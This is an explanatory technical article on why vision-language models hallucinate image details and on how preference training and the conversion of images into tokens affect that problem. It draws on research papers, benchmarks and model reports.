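# Training vision-language models on human feedback to reduce hallucination, and how image tokens shape the task

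## Vision-language models, visual hallucination and learning from preferences

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people use them to describe photographs, read labels and ask about whatever is in front of a phone camera. The models also describe things that the image does not show, an error researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce it is to train the model on people's judgements about which of two answers is more faithful to the image.

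*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a photograph shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it, and the question asks for the rider's gender. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, answered that the rider was a woman. A second version, which the group had trained on better example answers, answered that the rider was a man. A third version, which they had trained further on human comparisons between answers, replied that the image gave too little information and showed only a parked motorcycle. This is a clear improvement, but the answer never states outright that there is no rider, and it goes on to explain that the rider could be a man or a woman.

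### What counts as a hallucination

A visual hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support. In the motorcycle example, both the rider and the gender are hallucinations, though the gender is the more obvious one. Early research dealt mostly with objects that a caption named but the image lacked. Sun and colleagues widened the term to cover attributes, relations between objects and the setting, and most later work uses this broader definition.

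*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) separates failures of faithfulness, where the text conflicts with the image, from failures of factuality, where it conflicts with established knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model can describe an image correctly and still make a false statement about the world. For example, a model might correctly identify a bridge in a photograph but give the wrong year for its opening, an error that closer attention to the image would not correct.

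Conversely, a statement can be true but have no support in the image. In another example from Sun and colleagues, the question is where a photo was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from a sign that welcomes people to the city. The model trained on human comparisons answered George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cited the sign as evidence. If the sign only welcomes people to Houston, the airport's name is a guess, even if it is correct. Sun and colleagues present the answer as an example of greater helpfulness.

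Training data often don't make this distinction clearly. Sun and colleagues told their annotators that hallucinations were inaccuracies unsupported by the image or by real-world knowledge, so an answer marked as hallucinated could have either problem. When a paper claims that a method "reduces hallucination", it helps to check which of the two was counted.

### Why imitation teaches guessing

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on everything already in the sequence. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step. The picture is part of the same sequence, represented by vectors called image tokens, but no step compares the finished sentence with the photograph. LLaVA began its answer with "The person riding the motorcycle", which the wording of the question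 had made likely. After that, almost any natural way of finishing the sentence would have been an error.

Supervised fine-tuning turns such a model into an assistant. Developers collect images and questions, each with a written answer, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make every token of the written answer more probable. The model learns by imitation, and Sun and colleagues see two ways this produces hallucination.

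One cause of hallucination is bad training data. LLaVA learned from about 150,000 conversations that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without access to the images. Some of those conversations describe things that are not in the image, and the model learns to do the same.

The other problem would remain even if every training answer were correct. For example, a human annotator may be able to read a café's sign in a photograph when the model cannot, perhaps because its vision encoder, the network that turns pixels into vectors, works at too low a resolution. If the annotator is asked for the café's name and writes "Roly's Café", training makes that answer more probable, even though the image tokens do not contain the name. The model can learn from this example to answer questions about a shop's name by confidently giving one. The annotator did nothing wrong,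 because whoever writes a training answer, person or machine, does not know what the model can extract from the picture. Sun and colleagues credit the general argument to a 2023 lecture at Berkeley by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

*HallE-Control* (2023) reached a similar explanation by studying detailed captions. When the encoder picks up an object mentioned in the training caption, the model learns to connect the word with the visual evidence. If the encoder misses the object, the model learns instead that the word usually goes with that kind of scene, and later supplies it unprompted. Raising the image resolution reduced the number of invented objects and increased the number of real ones mentioned, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

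Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Bridging the Visual Gap*. They took photographs with long human-written descriptions and had a language model turn each description into questions, such as how many limousines stand under a monorail track. The vision-language model they planned to train answered each question several times. If more than a fifth of its answers to a question were wrong, a language model edited the detail being asked about out of the description, changing "three limousines" to "vehicles", for example. They then fine-tuned one copy of the vision-language model on the original descriptions and another on the edited ones, and human judges checked the resulting captions statement by statement.

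The share of statements that contradicted the image fell from 33.4% to 17.1% for LLaVA-7B and from 51.8% to 34.5% for the smaller TinyLLaVA. PaliGemma's drop from 20.4% to 18.3% means little, since the judges saw only 20 images per model. LLaVA-7B's captions also shrank from 109 words to 55 on average and covered 31.8% of the details in the reference descriptions, down from 48.1%. Shorter captions alone do not explain the result, because the group got a worse balance between accuracy and detail when they simply cut sentences from the training captions.

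Newer models show the same weakness. In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on 9,647 human-written descriptions from the same collection and measured factuality, the share of a caption's statements that were correct when checked against the image and a reference text. Factuality fell from 68.3% to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 64.1% to 58.2% for InternVL3.5-4B, while the amount of detail covered hardly changed. They repeated the training on the same photographs with machine-written captions, from a pipeline that prompts a model with notes on its own recurring errors. Factuality was then slightly above the starting point, at 69.9% and 66.5%. The two sets of captions probably differ in style as well as in how much visual perception they require, so this comparison is less controlled than the editing experiment, but the results are consistent.

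One remedy is to write training answers that stay within what the model can make out, but this limit differs between models. Yanuka and colleagues found that all three of their models failed a shared set of questions, and that each also failed a separate set of its own. A dataset edited for one model therefore fits another poorly, and researchers have to repeat the probing whenever the model changes.

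### Learning from comparisons

Preference training starts from existing answers, which in many set-ups were written by the model being trained. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and question, with the better one marked. One pair in Sun and colleagues' work is about a cat on a couch. The first answer describes the cat's front paws as tucked under its chest, when they are in front of it. The second describes only how comfortable the couch is, and the annotator preferred it.

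The annotator still does not know what the model can extract from the image, but this now matters less. If the model guesses at shop names and is mostly wrong, the annotator will usually prefer an answer that describes the sign as illegible, and training will discourage guessing. The correction is imperfect because the annotator will still prefer a guess that happens to be right.

In preference training, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the answers it could give. Training shifts probability towards the kind of answer that people preferred. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model made before training starts, and training penalizes the policy for moving far from it. Without this penalty, the policy can learn to give answers that score well but are no more accurate than before.

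A reward model supplies such scores. It is a separate model trained on preference pairs. Given an image, a question and an answer, it returns a number that is higher for the kind of answer people chose. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The alternative is to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO (direct preference optimization) is the standard method of this type.

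*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two routes. More than 50 people annotated 120,000 pairs over two months. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then used its scores to weight each pair in direct training.

All this is expensive, and better filtering of the imitation data would be cheaper. In a preliminary test, Sun and colleagues used their reward model to filter LLaVA's training conversations and fine-tuned again on the remainder, but scores on their hallucination benchmark barely changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback in imitation, since the model is never shown which of its own outputs are wrong. They acknowledge that the reward model may also have been too weak a filter, so the test does not establish whether better filtering would work.

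Developers were slow to adopt the method. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that leading vision-language models seldom went through a rigorous stage of this kind and typically stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Some developers have since gone beyond supervised fine-tuning. InternVL3.5, a family of open models from later that year, was also trained with reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning does not have to use human preferences.

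### What the errors do in use

Blind people who use vision-language models to find out what is in front of them can't check the answers by looking, which is how sighted users can catch many hallucinations. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and collected two weeks of diary entries from each in late 2024. The app first described a photo in one sentence and then took questions. The researchers defined hallucination as information without matching visual evidence, and found none in 91.8% of the opening descriptions.

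The app did worse on follow-up questions. Of 549 questions that the photo could have answered, 22.2% got a wholly or partly false answer, or 26% if we leave out the questions that the app declined, ignored or failed to process. Requests to read text or graphics did worst, with false information in 34.6% of cases. These mistakes were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dosage of 200 mg where the label had 100 mg. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app answered that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see it. A false denial like this misleads as badly as an invented object. When text in a photo was unreadable, the model gave a confident answer instead of declining, as we would expect from the café example.

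Participants nonetheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its error rates may not apply to current systems, but descriptions are still hard for users to check. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of people who use the description service Be My AI, reports that they have to test doubtful descriptions against their own knowledge of a space or ask another person for help, even though many of them used the service to avoid having to ask.

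Many people are exposed to such errors. The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). OpenAI announced the same year that its models reach more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) also lists Google Lens, which searches from a camera image. These totals count users of the products, not questions about pictures. In Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode, one interaction in five involves a live camera feed or a shared screen, according to Google.

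Reducing visual hallucination through training starts with understanding how an image becomes part of the token sequence, because that limits what the model can report about it. The next step is to diagnose whether a detail never reached the language model or reached it without affecting the answer, since the two faults need different treatment. Errors then need a measure that works both before and after training. It makes sense to collect feedback only once these steps are done. People can give feedback by ranking or correcting answers, and other models can supply it more cheaply. A model trained on this feedback can learn to prefer the better answer from the text alone, without using the image, and the same problem arises in reinforcement learning for visual reasoning. Image tokens add to the cost of every step, and a developer who uses fewer of them to save money has to find out how that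 affects the errors before deciding how much of the problem preference training can solve.

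## How an image becomes part of the token sequence

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, a projector converts those vectors to the format the language model uses for words, and the language model takes the result as part of its prompt. The language model never receives the pixels, so whatever it writes about an image has to come from these vectors, the text around them, or what it learned in training.

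LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, is a simple example of the design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and researchers still use it to test methods for reducing hallucination, as in *SeeMe* (2026). Most newer models follow the same steps with some changes.

### From pixels to image tokens

The software scales and pads the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, so it starts out as a list of 588 numbers.

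The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It converts each list into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds information about the patch's place in the grid. The vectors then pass through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each layer applies an operation called attention, which compares every vector with all the others and mixes in information from those that match best. A plain blue patch can therefore end up with a different vector depending on whether the rest of the picture shows a beach or a bathroom. The encoder outputs 576 vectors, one for each patch, and each vector carries some information about the patch's surroundings.

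These vectors are too short for the language model. In the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, which has 13 billion weights, the language model represents each text token by 5,120 numbers. The projector bridges the gap. The original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix W:

h = W z

Here z is the encoder's vector for one patch and h is the resulting image token. LLaVA-1.5 uses two matrices with a fixed function, GELU, between them:

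h = W₂ GELU(W₁ z)

GELU lets positive numbers through almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones, so the projector can learn conversions that no single matrix can express. In Liu and colleagues' tests leading to LLaVA-1.5, this change modestly raised the score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, from 46.8 to 47.3.

The projector handles each patch separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 come out. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, instead joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end and projects them into one image token. The sizes below are for a 336 by 336 image and come from *X-LLaVA* (2024) for LLaVA-1.5 and the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) for Qwen2.5-VL.

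| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of 14 × 14 pixels | 576 | 576 |
| Encoder output | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers | 576 vectors of 1,280 numbers |
| After joining neighbours | no joining | 144 vectors of 5,120 numbers |
| Image tokens | 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers | 144 vectors of 3,584 numbers |
| Each text token | 5,120 numbers | 3,584 numbers |

*Native Visual Understanding* (2025) also reduces 576 vectors to 144 by averaging each group of four. Averaging removes any differences between the four patches, whereas joining their vectors lets the projector learn which differences to keep.

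In the last step, the software looks up a vector for each text token in a table and inserts the image tokens at a placeholder in the prompt. If the prompt has 40 text tokens, LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 616 vectors, 94% of which come from the image. Some models also mark the image's boundaries. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) puts one special text token before the image and another after it.

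The image usually comes before the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes for LLaVA. This order matters because each position in these language models can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. When the image comes first, its tokens are processed without access to the question. The tokens of a photograph of a parked motorcycle therefore produce the same internal vectors whether the user asks about the rider or the road, and the model has to select the relevant information when it processes the question and answer tokens. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA on both orders, placing the image before or after the first question at random.

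### How image tokens resemble and differ from text tokens

Once an image token is in the sequence, the language model processes it much like a word. It goes through the same layers, and the same weights compute its part in attention. It also takes up space in the same cache, which stores intermediate results for every position so that the software does not have to repeat the whole computation for each new token. The encoder runs once, and the model can then use the stored results for all 576 image tokens when generating each token of the answer.

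In some recent models, an answer token can attend to individual image tokens in only a fraction of the layers. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the language model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a separate entry for each token. In the 32-layer version, individual image tokens are therefore accessible in only eight layers.

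Text tokens come from a fixed list. Qwen2.5-VL's vocabulary has 151,646 entries, and every occurrence of an entry starts from the same vector. Image tokens are continuous, meaning that the projector can output any combination of 3,584 numbers instead of choosing from a list. Two photographs of the same cup will almost never produce the same numbers. Liu and colleagues compared training the projector to training a "visual tokenizer", but unlike an ordinary tokenizer, the projector doesn't return an entry number that one can look up.

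The language model never has to predict an image token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A continuous image token has no vocabulary entry, so the model can't assign it a probability. Developers therefore mask these positions, meaning they leave them out of the loss. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL processed 1.4 trillion tokens in pretraining, including image tokens, but that only the text tokens counted towards the loss.

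For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues masked the user's questions as well. If the answer consists of the tokens x₁ to x_L, training raises this product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × … × p(x_L | image, question, x₁ … x_L₋₁)

The image appears in every factor as a condition, and in none as something to predict.

### What preference training can change

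DPO and PPO also work with the probability of a whole answer. Its logarithm is a sum with one term for each of the answer's tokens:

log π(y | v, x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, v the image, x the question and y the answer. The loss has no term for image tokens, so nothing in it compares them with the photograph. Suppose the preferred answer places a cat's paws in front of its chest and the rejected answer places them underneath. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, partly by adjusting how information from the image positions is used in the answer tokens. If the projector and the encoder are trainable, gradients also pass back through the image tokens and update the weights that produce them. The loss can change the image tokens only through this path.

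The two sequences in an ordinary preference pair are also identical up to the first word where the answers differ. Training can therefore favour the better answer by changing how the model uses the image, or by making certain phrases more likely whatever the image shows.

The correction reaches only the parts of the model that the developers have not frozen. In the first stage of LLaVA's training, Liu and colleagues trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the projector and the language model together, keeping the encoder frozen in both stages. Larger projects train the encoder too, but mostly in the early stages. For Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues trained all three parts in the second stage and froze the encoder for the final stage of instruction training. ByteDance froze the encoder of Seed1.5-VL during supervised fine-tuning, before the model learned from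 human feedback, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Preference training usually freezes the encoder and trains the language model, often together with the projector. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, for example, stayed frozen during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This limits what the model can learn from preferences. If the encoder's output doesn't preserve the name on a café's sign, no change to the language model will recover it. The policy and the reference model also receive the same encoder output for every image, so any difference between their answers must arise after the encoder.

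Training the encoder on preferences would in principle loosen this limit, but preference datasets are small compared with the data developers use to connect vision and language. In *MiniCPM-V*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that just the first stage of training the projector for Qwen3-VL, a later Alibaba model, used about 67 billion tokens. A few thousand comparisons between texts are probably too few to train an encoder to capture new kinds of detail.

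### Resamplers and cross-attention

Some early designs passed far fewer vectors to the language model. BLIP-2, which Salesforce released in 2023, used a module called a Q-Former with 32 learned queries. These are vectors that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every image. Each query attends to all the patch vectors and combines information from them into one output, so the language model receives 32 image tokens regardless of the number of patches. Modules of this kind are called resamplers.

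Resamplers such as the Q-Former remove the link between tokens and locations in the image. In LLaVA-1.5, each image token corresponds to one patch, even though it also carries information from elsewhere in the image. Each of the Q-Former's 32 output vectors can combine information from any part of the image, and together they have to hold enough to answer almost any question a user might ask.

Liu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to argue that the simpler projector is enough. They compared it with InstructBLIP, which builds on BLIP-2 and whose resampler, the Q-Former, was pretrained on 129 million image-text pairs. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 pairs for the corresponding stage and scored 58.2 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, against InstructBLIP's 50.1. Both models used a language model with 7 billion weights. However, LLaVA-1.5 also had a higher image resolution, different training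 data and a fine-tuned language model, while InstructBLIP kept its language model frozen. The comparison is therefore good evidence for LLaVA-1.5 as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the resampler.

DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) keeps the image out of the text sequence, except for a marker that shows where it belongs. A resampler produces 64 vectors per image, and the text positions collect information from these vectors through cross-attention layers added between the layers of a frozen language model. For preference training, this is much the same as LLaVA, since the image can affect the answer only through what the text positions collect from it.

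### Tiling and native resolution

LLaVA-1.5's encoder accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, which is too low a resolution for a page of print or a busy street. One solution is to cut a large image into tiles of that size. In a variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD, Liu and colleagues encoded each tile separately and put the resulting grids of vectors back together. They also added the vectors of a shrunken copy of the whole image, because the encoder processes each tile without information about the others.

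MiniCPM-V, a family of models for phones, combines tiling with a resampler. Its software first estimates how many tiles an image needs. For an image of width W and height H, and an encoder trained on squares of 448 pixels, the number is

N = ⌈(W × H) / (448 × 448)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. It then considers arrangements with N tiles, or one more or one fewer, and chooses the one whose tiles are closest to square. An image of 1,344 by 896 pixels needs six tiles, and three columns of two give perfect squares. With the overview, that makes seven pieces. The encoder turns each into 1,024 vectors, or 7,168 in total. In the version that Yao and colleagues call MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a resampler with 96 queries reduces these to 672 image tokens. Marker tokens enclose each piece, and a line break separates the rows, so that the language model can work out how the pieces fit together.

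InternVL3.5 varies the number of tokens with the image's content. It assigns 256 tokens to parts that are rich in meaning and 64 to background, which halves the total, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

The other solution is an encoder that accepts images of different sizes. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes this change in Alibaba's models. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and compressed it to a fixed number of tokens. Qwen2-VL and its successors keep each image close to its original size and shape, so the number of tokens grows with the number of pixels. Qwen2-VL divides a 224 by 224 image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and merges them into 64 image tokens. The two boundary markers bring the total to 66.

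An encoder for images of any size needs a flexible way to record where each patch is. The Qwen models use a two-dimensional form of rotary position encoding, or RoPE. Attention compares a query vector from the patch collecting information with a key vector from each patch it might collect from, and RoPE rotates both vectors by angles that depend on their patches' positions. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) gives a minimal example with a query of four numbers at column m₁ and row m₂. The first two numbers, treated as a point in a plane, rotate by the angle m₁θ, and the other two rotate by m₂θ. A key at column n₁ and row n₂ rotates in the same way. When attention multiplies the two vectors together, the patches' positions affect the result only through the differences (m₁ − n₁)θ and (m₂ − n₂)θ, which depend on how far apart the patches are in each direction. Real models do this with many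 pairs of numbers and many values of θ.

The language model also needs positions for image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 numbers them consecutively, row by row, as it does words, so a patch is 24 steps away from the one directly below it. In Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues gave every token three position numbers, for time, height and width. For text, all three are equal. Suppose ten text tokens, numbered 0 to 9, precede an image of 12 by 12 tokens. All the image tokens have time position 10, while their height and width positions run from 10 to 21. The text after the image starts at 22, instead of at 154 as it would with consecutive numbering. This scheme places vertical neighbours one step apart and uses few position numbers even for a large image.

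Zooming in can show a model more detail, but the model has to work out again where that detail belongs. Some systems let the model request a crop, which the software encodes as a new image with positions starting again from zero. *ResVision* (2026) compared the vectors for the same spot in the full image and in the crop. When the crop's sides were an eighth as long as the original's, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.389 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.264 for unrelated patches. Matching spots between the two images by similarity worked in only 28% of cases. Some of this loss comes from the missing surroundings, since the encoder's attention stops at the edge of the crop.

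### Token counts in current models

Leading commercial models also use more tokens for larger images, or let the customer choose how many to use. Claude uses one token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, with partial blocks at the edges counted as whole ones, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Vision*. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image therefore takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the result by 1.2 for billing. For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists settings of about 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens per image.

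These pages explain what customers pay for but reveal little about how the models work inside. The block sizes match those of open models. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL, which merges four patches of 14 by 14. In Qwen3-VL, which has slightly larger patches, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The table compares token counts for an 896 by 896 pixel image. The Qwen figures come from *VTCBench* (2025), and most of the others follow from the rules above.

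| Model | How it divides the image | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | shrinks it to 336 × 336 | 576 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | four tiles and an overview, 96 tokens each | 480 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | blocks of 28 × 28 pixels | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL | blocks of 32 × 32 pixels | 784 |
| Claude | blocks of 28 × 28 pixels | 1,024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | blocks of 32 × 32 pixels | 784 (billed as 941) |
| Gemini 4 | depends on the chosen setting | about 1,120 by default |

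Most of these models also limit the number of tokens per image. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept up to 4,784. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels would need 10,764, so the software shrinks it to 2,576 by 1,449 before encoding, which removes more than half of the pixels. Anyone who collects preferences should know about such limits, because an annotator who checks answers against the full-size photograph may reward a detail that was lost in the resizing, which brings back the guessing problem from imitation learning.

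Qwen3-VL also departs from the common design by adding image information inside the language model as well as at the input. It takes additional vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder, projects them separately, and adds them to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model, which does not lengthen the sequence. The technique comes from DeepStack, a 2024 model that used the later additions for detail. DeepStack's input has 576 tokens from a 336-pixel view, and the additions come from a version of the image with twice the resolution in each direction.

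Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the input tokens or the later additions. They took 64 photographs and recoloured one object at a time from red to blue. The model received the altered picture through one route and the original through the other, and had to name the object's colour. In the versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion weights, altering only the input tokens changed between 65% and 74% of the answers, while altering only the later additions changed none. In the original DeepStack, altering only the input tokens changed 5% of the answers, while altering only the later additions changed 63%.

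Qwen3-VL does use the later additions in other conditions. In a test with artificial images, blurring both routes lowered the accuracy of each of the two versions by 50 percentage points. Leaving the later additions sharp restored 48 of those points for the larger version but only 8 for the smaller one. An experimenter who blanks the input tokens to test whether such a model relies on the image should therefore blank the later additions too, or some of the picture may still reach the model.

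### Discrete image tokens

A few models turn images into tokens that have vocabulary entries. The encoder produces a vector for each region of the image. The software then replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and uses that entry's number as the token. Meta's Chameleon (2024) represents a 512 by 512 image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Emu3, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the same year, represents an image of that size as 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768 entries.

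Because these tokens come from a list, the model can predict them like words, and developers can include them in the training loss. The same network can then both read and generate images. However, converting an image to these tokens loses information. Specifying one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so Chameleon's language model receives a whole image as about 1.7 kilobytes. An and colleagues write that this kind of compression permanently removes low-level features that fine-grained visual tasks need. They report that leading models that answer only in text mostly use continuous vectors, and name Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 as examples. Developers are trying to lose less information. LongCat-Next (2026), for instance, trains its codebook together with the language model instead of fixing it beforehand.

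Discrete image tokens change little about preference training against hallucination. Both answers in a pair still follow the same image tokens in the prompt, and DPO still compares log-probabilities summed over the text tokens of each answer. The preference loss would apply directly to image tokens only if the model were generating an image.

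## Missing image information and unused image information as sources of error

When a vision-language model gets a detail wrong, either the image tokens lacked that detail or the language model failed to use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but feedback on answers can help far more when the detail was present but unused than when it was missing.

Annotators usually record what kind of statement was wrong. M-HalDetect, a dataset of detailed image descriptions, marks hallucinated objects, attributes and relations, as Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues note in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026). Separate labels for errors about numbers, positions, actions and text also help. The table gives likely causes for each type.

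| Error | Example | If the detail is missing | If the detail is unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a chair beside a sofa that stands alone | an unclear shape could be a chair | sofas and chairs usually appear together |
| Attribute | a green banana described as yellow | the banana covers only a few pixels | most bananas in captions are yellow |
| Number | two legs on an ostrich edited to have three | the items overlap or blur into one | ostriches have two legs |
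| Position | a cat's paws under its chest instead of in front | the vectors record the parts but not their arrangement | cats often sit that way |
| Action | a man "riding" a parked motorcycle | his feet are out of view | captions often pair motorcycles with riding |
| Text | the wrong name on a café sign | the letters shrink to a few pixels | another name is more common |

Any type of error can come from either fault, so an annotator's label alone does not identify the cause.

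### Details that never reach the language model

Shrinking an image is the simplest way to lose detail. LLaVA-1.5 reduces a photograph 2,000 pixels wide to 336, so a letter 12 pixels tall becomes 2 pixels tall, too small to distinguish an "e" from an "o" at any later step. An object 60 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide, which is less than one patch, so a few vectors have to represent both the object and its surroundings.

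An encoder can also lose a difference that is large and clear in the pixels. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of photographs that look different but that CLIP, LLaVA's encoder, represents almost identically. They computed one vector per image with each of two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without text, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both images in a pair. People got 95.7% of the individual questions right. On the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 and most other models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better.

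The benchmark, called MMVP, is commonly cited as evidence that the encoder is the bottleneck. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types and found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

However, their search compared one summary vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors, which can differ even when the summaries nearly match. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested how much this matters using pairs of photographs that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. Each system had to match both photographs to their captions. CLIP, which compares its summary vector with each caption, got 1.9% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, with the same frozen encoder, got 93.2%, so the patch vectors did contain the information about position. On MMVP,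 which they converted to the same format, CLIP scored 14.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0%, so LLaVA-1.5 still failed on most of those pairs.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector. It answered 8.7% of the left/right pairs correctly, while a version with patch vectors answered 68.9% correctly. The two versions learned from the same answers and differed only in their image input, so this is a clear case of missing information.

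Newer encoders do better than CLIP but still fail on most of the image pairs in a version of MMVP that tests encoders alone. Tong and colleagues measured 20.0% for CLIP at 336 pixels, 37.8% for Google's SigLIP and 39.3% for the best model they tried. A CLIP-type encoder with five billion weights reached only 33.3%. None got more than 26.7% of the orientation pairs right, though each type had only 15 pairs.

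More recent studies use probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal vectors. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applied them to 14 encoders, including those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The probes recovered counts and local structure well, but rarely the complete answers to two harder tasks, one about how colours are distributed. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports that probes read horizontal and vertical position almost perfectly from the image tokens of every model tested, but read colour and what belongs to the foreground only weakly at any depth in the model.

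A detail can be present in image tokens even when a probe fails to recover it. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a probe on the patch vectors before the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder explained about 3% of the variation in the slant of a textured surface. After one layer, a probe explained more than 99%. The layer's only input was those patch vectors, so they must have contained the slant in a form that the first probe could not read. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five attributes that a vision-language model identified at least 93% of the time, while no probe got above 67%. The probes used an average of an object's tokens, which may have diluted details that occupy only a few tokens, such as hair.

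### Details that the language model does not use

A successful probe is more informative because it shows that the detail was available. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the error comes from how it used that detail. One common cause is the language prior, which is what the model would predict from the text alone.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied this with 197 pairs of images, each an ordinary picture and an edited one with a different count, such as a two-legged and a three-legged ostrich. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers then trained probes to read the count from every layer of the language model at the position just before the answer. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a reliable probe at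 some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-weight version. In these cases, information about the true count had reached the position just before the answer, but later layers favoured the familiar count. The remaining errors could come from either missing or unused information.

To check that the late layers affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues copied the internal vector at that position from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary one. This had little effect in the early and middle layers, but at layer 27 of 36 it began to shift the model's scores clearly towards the edited count.

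Objects that usually occur together produce the same kind of error. Many photographs of a sofa also contain a chair, so the word "chair" becomes likely once a description has mentioned the sofa. The POPE benchmark tests for this by asking a model about absent objects that would fit the scene. The RLHF-V project counts how often a model mentions a scene's typical objects when they are missing.

Such errors are more likely in long answers, because the text in the sequence grows while the number of image tokens stays the same. After a model describes a chair that isn't in the image, its next sentence may describe someone sitting in it.

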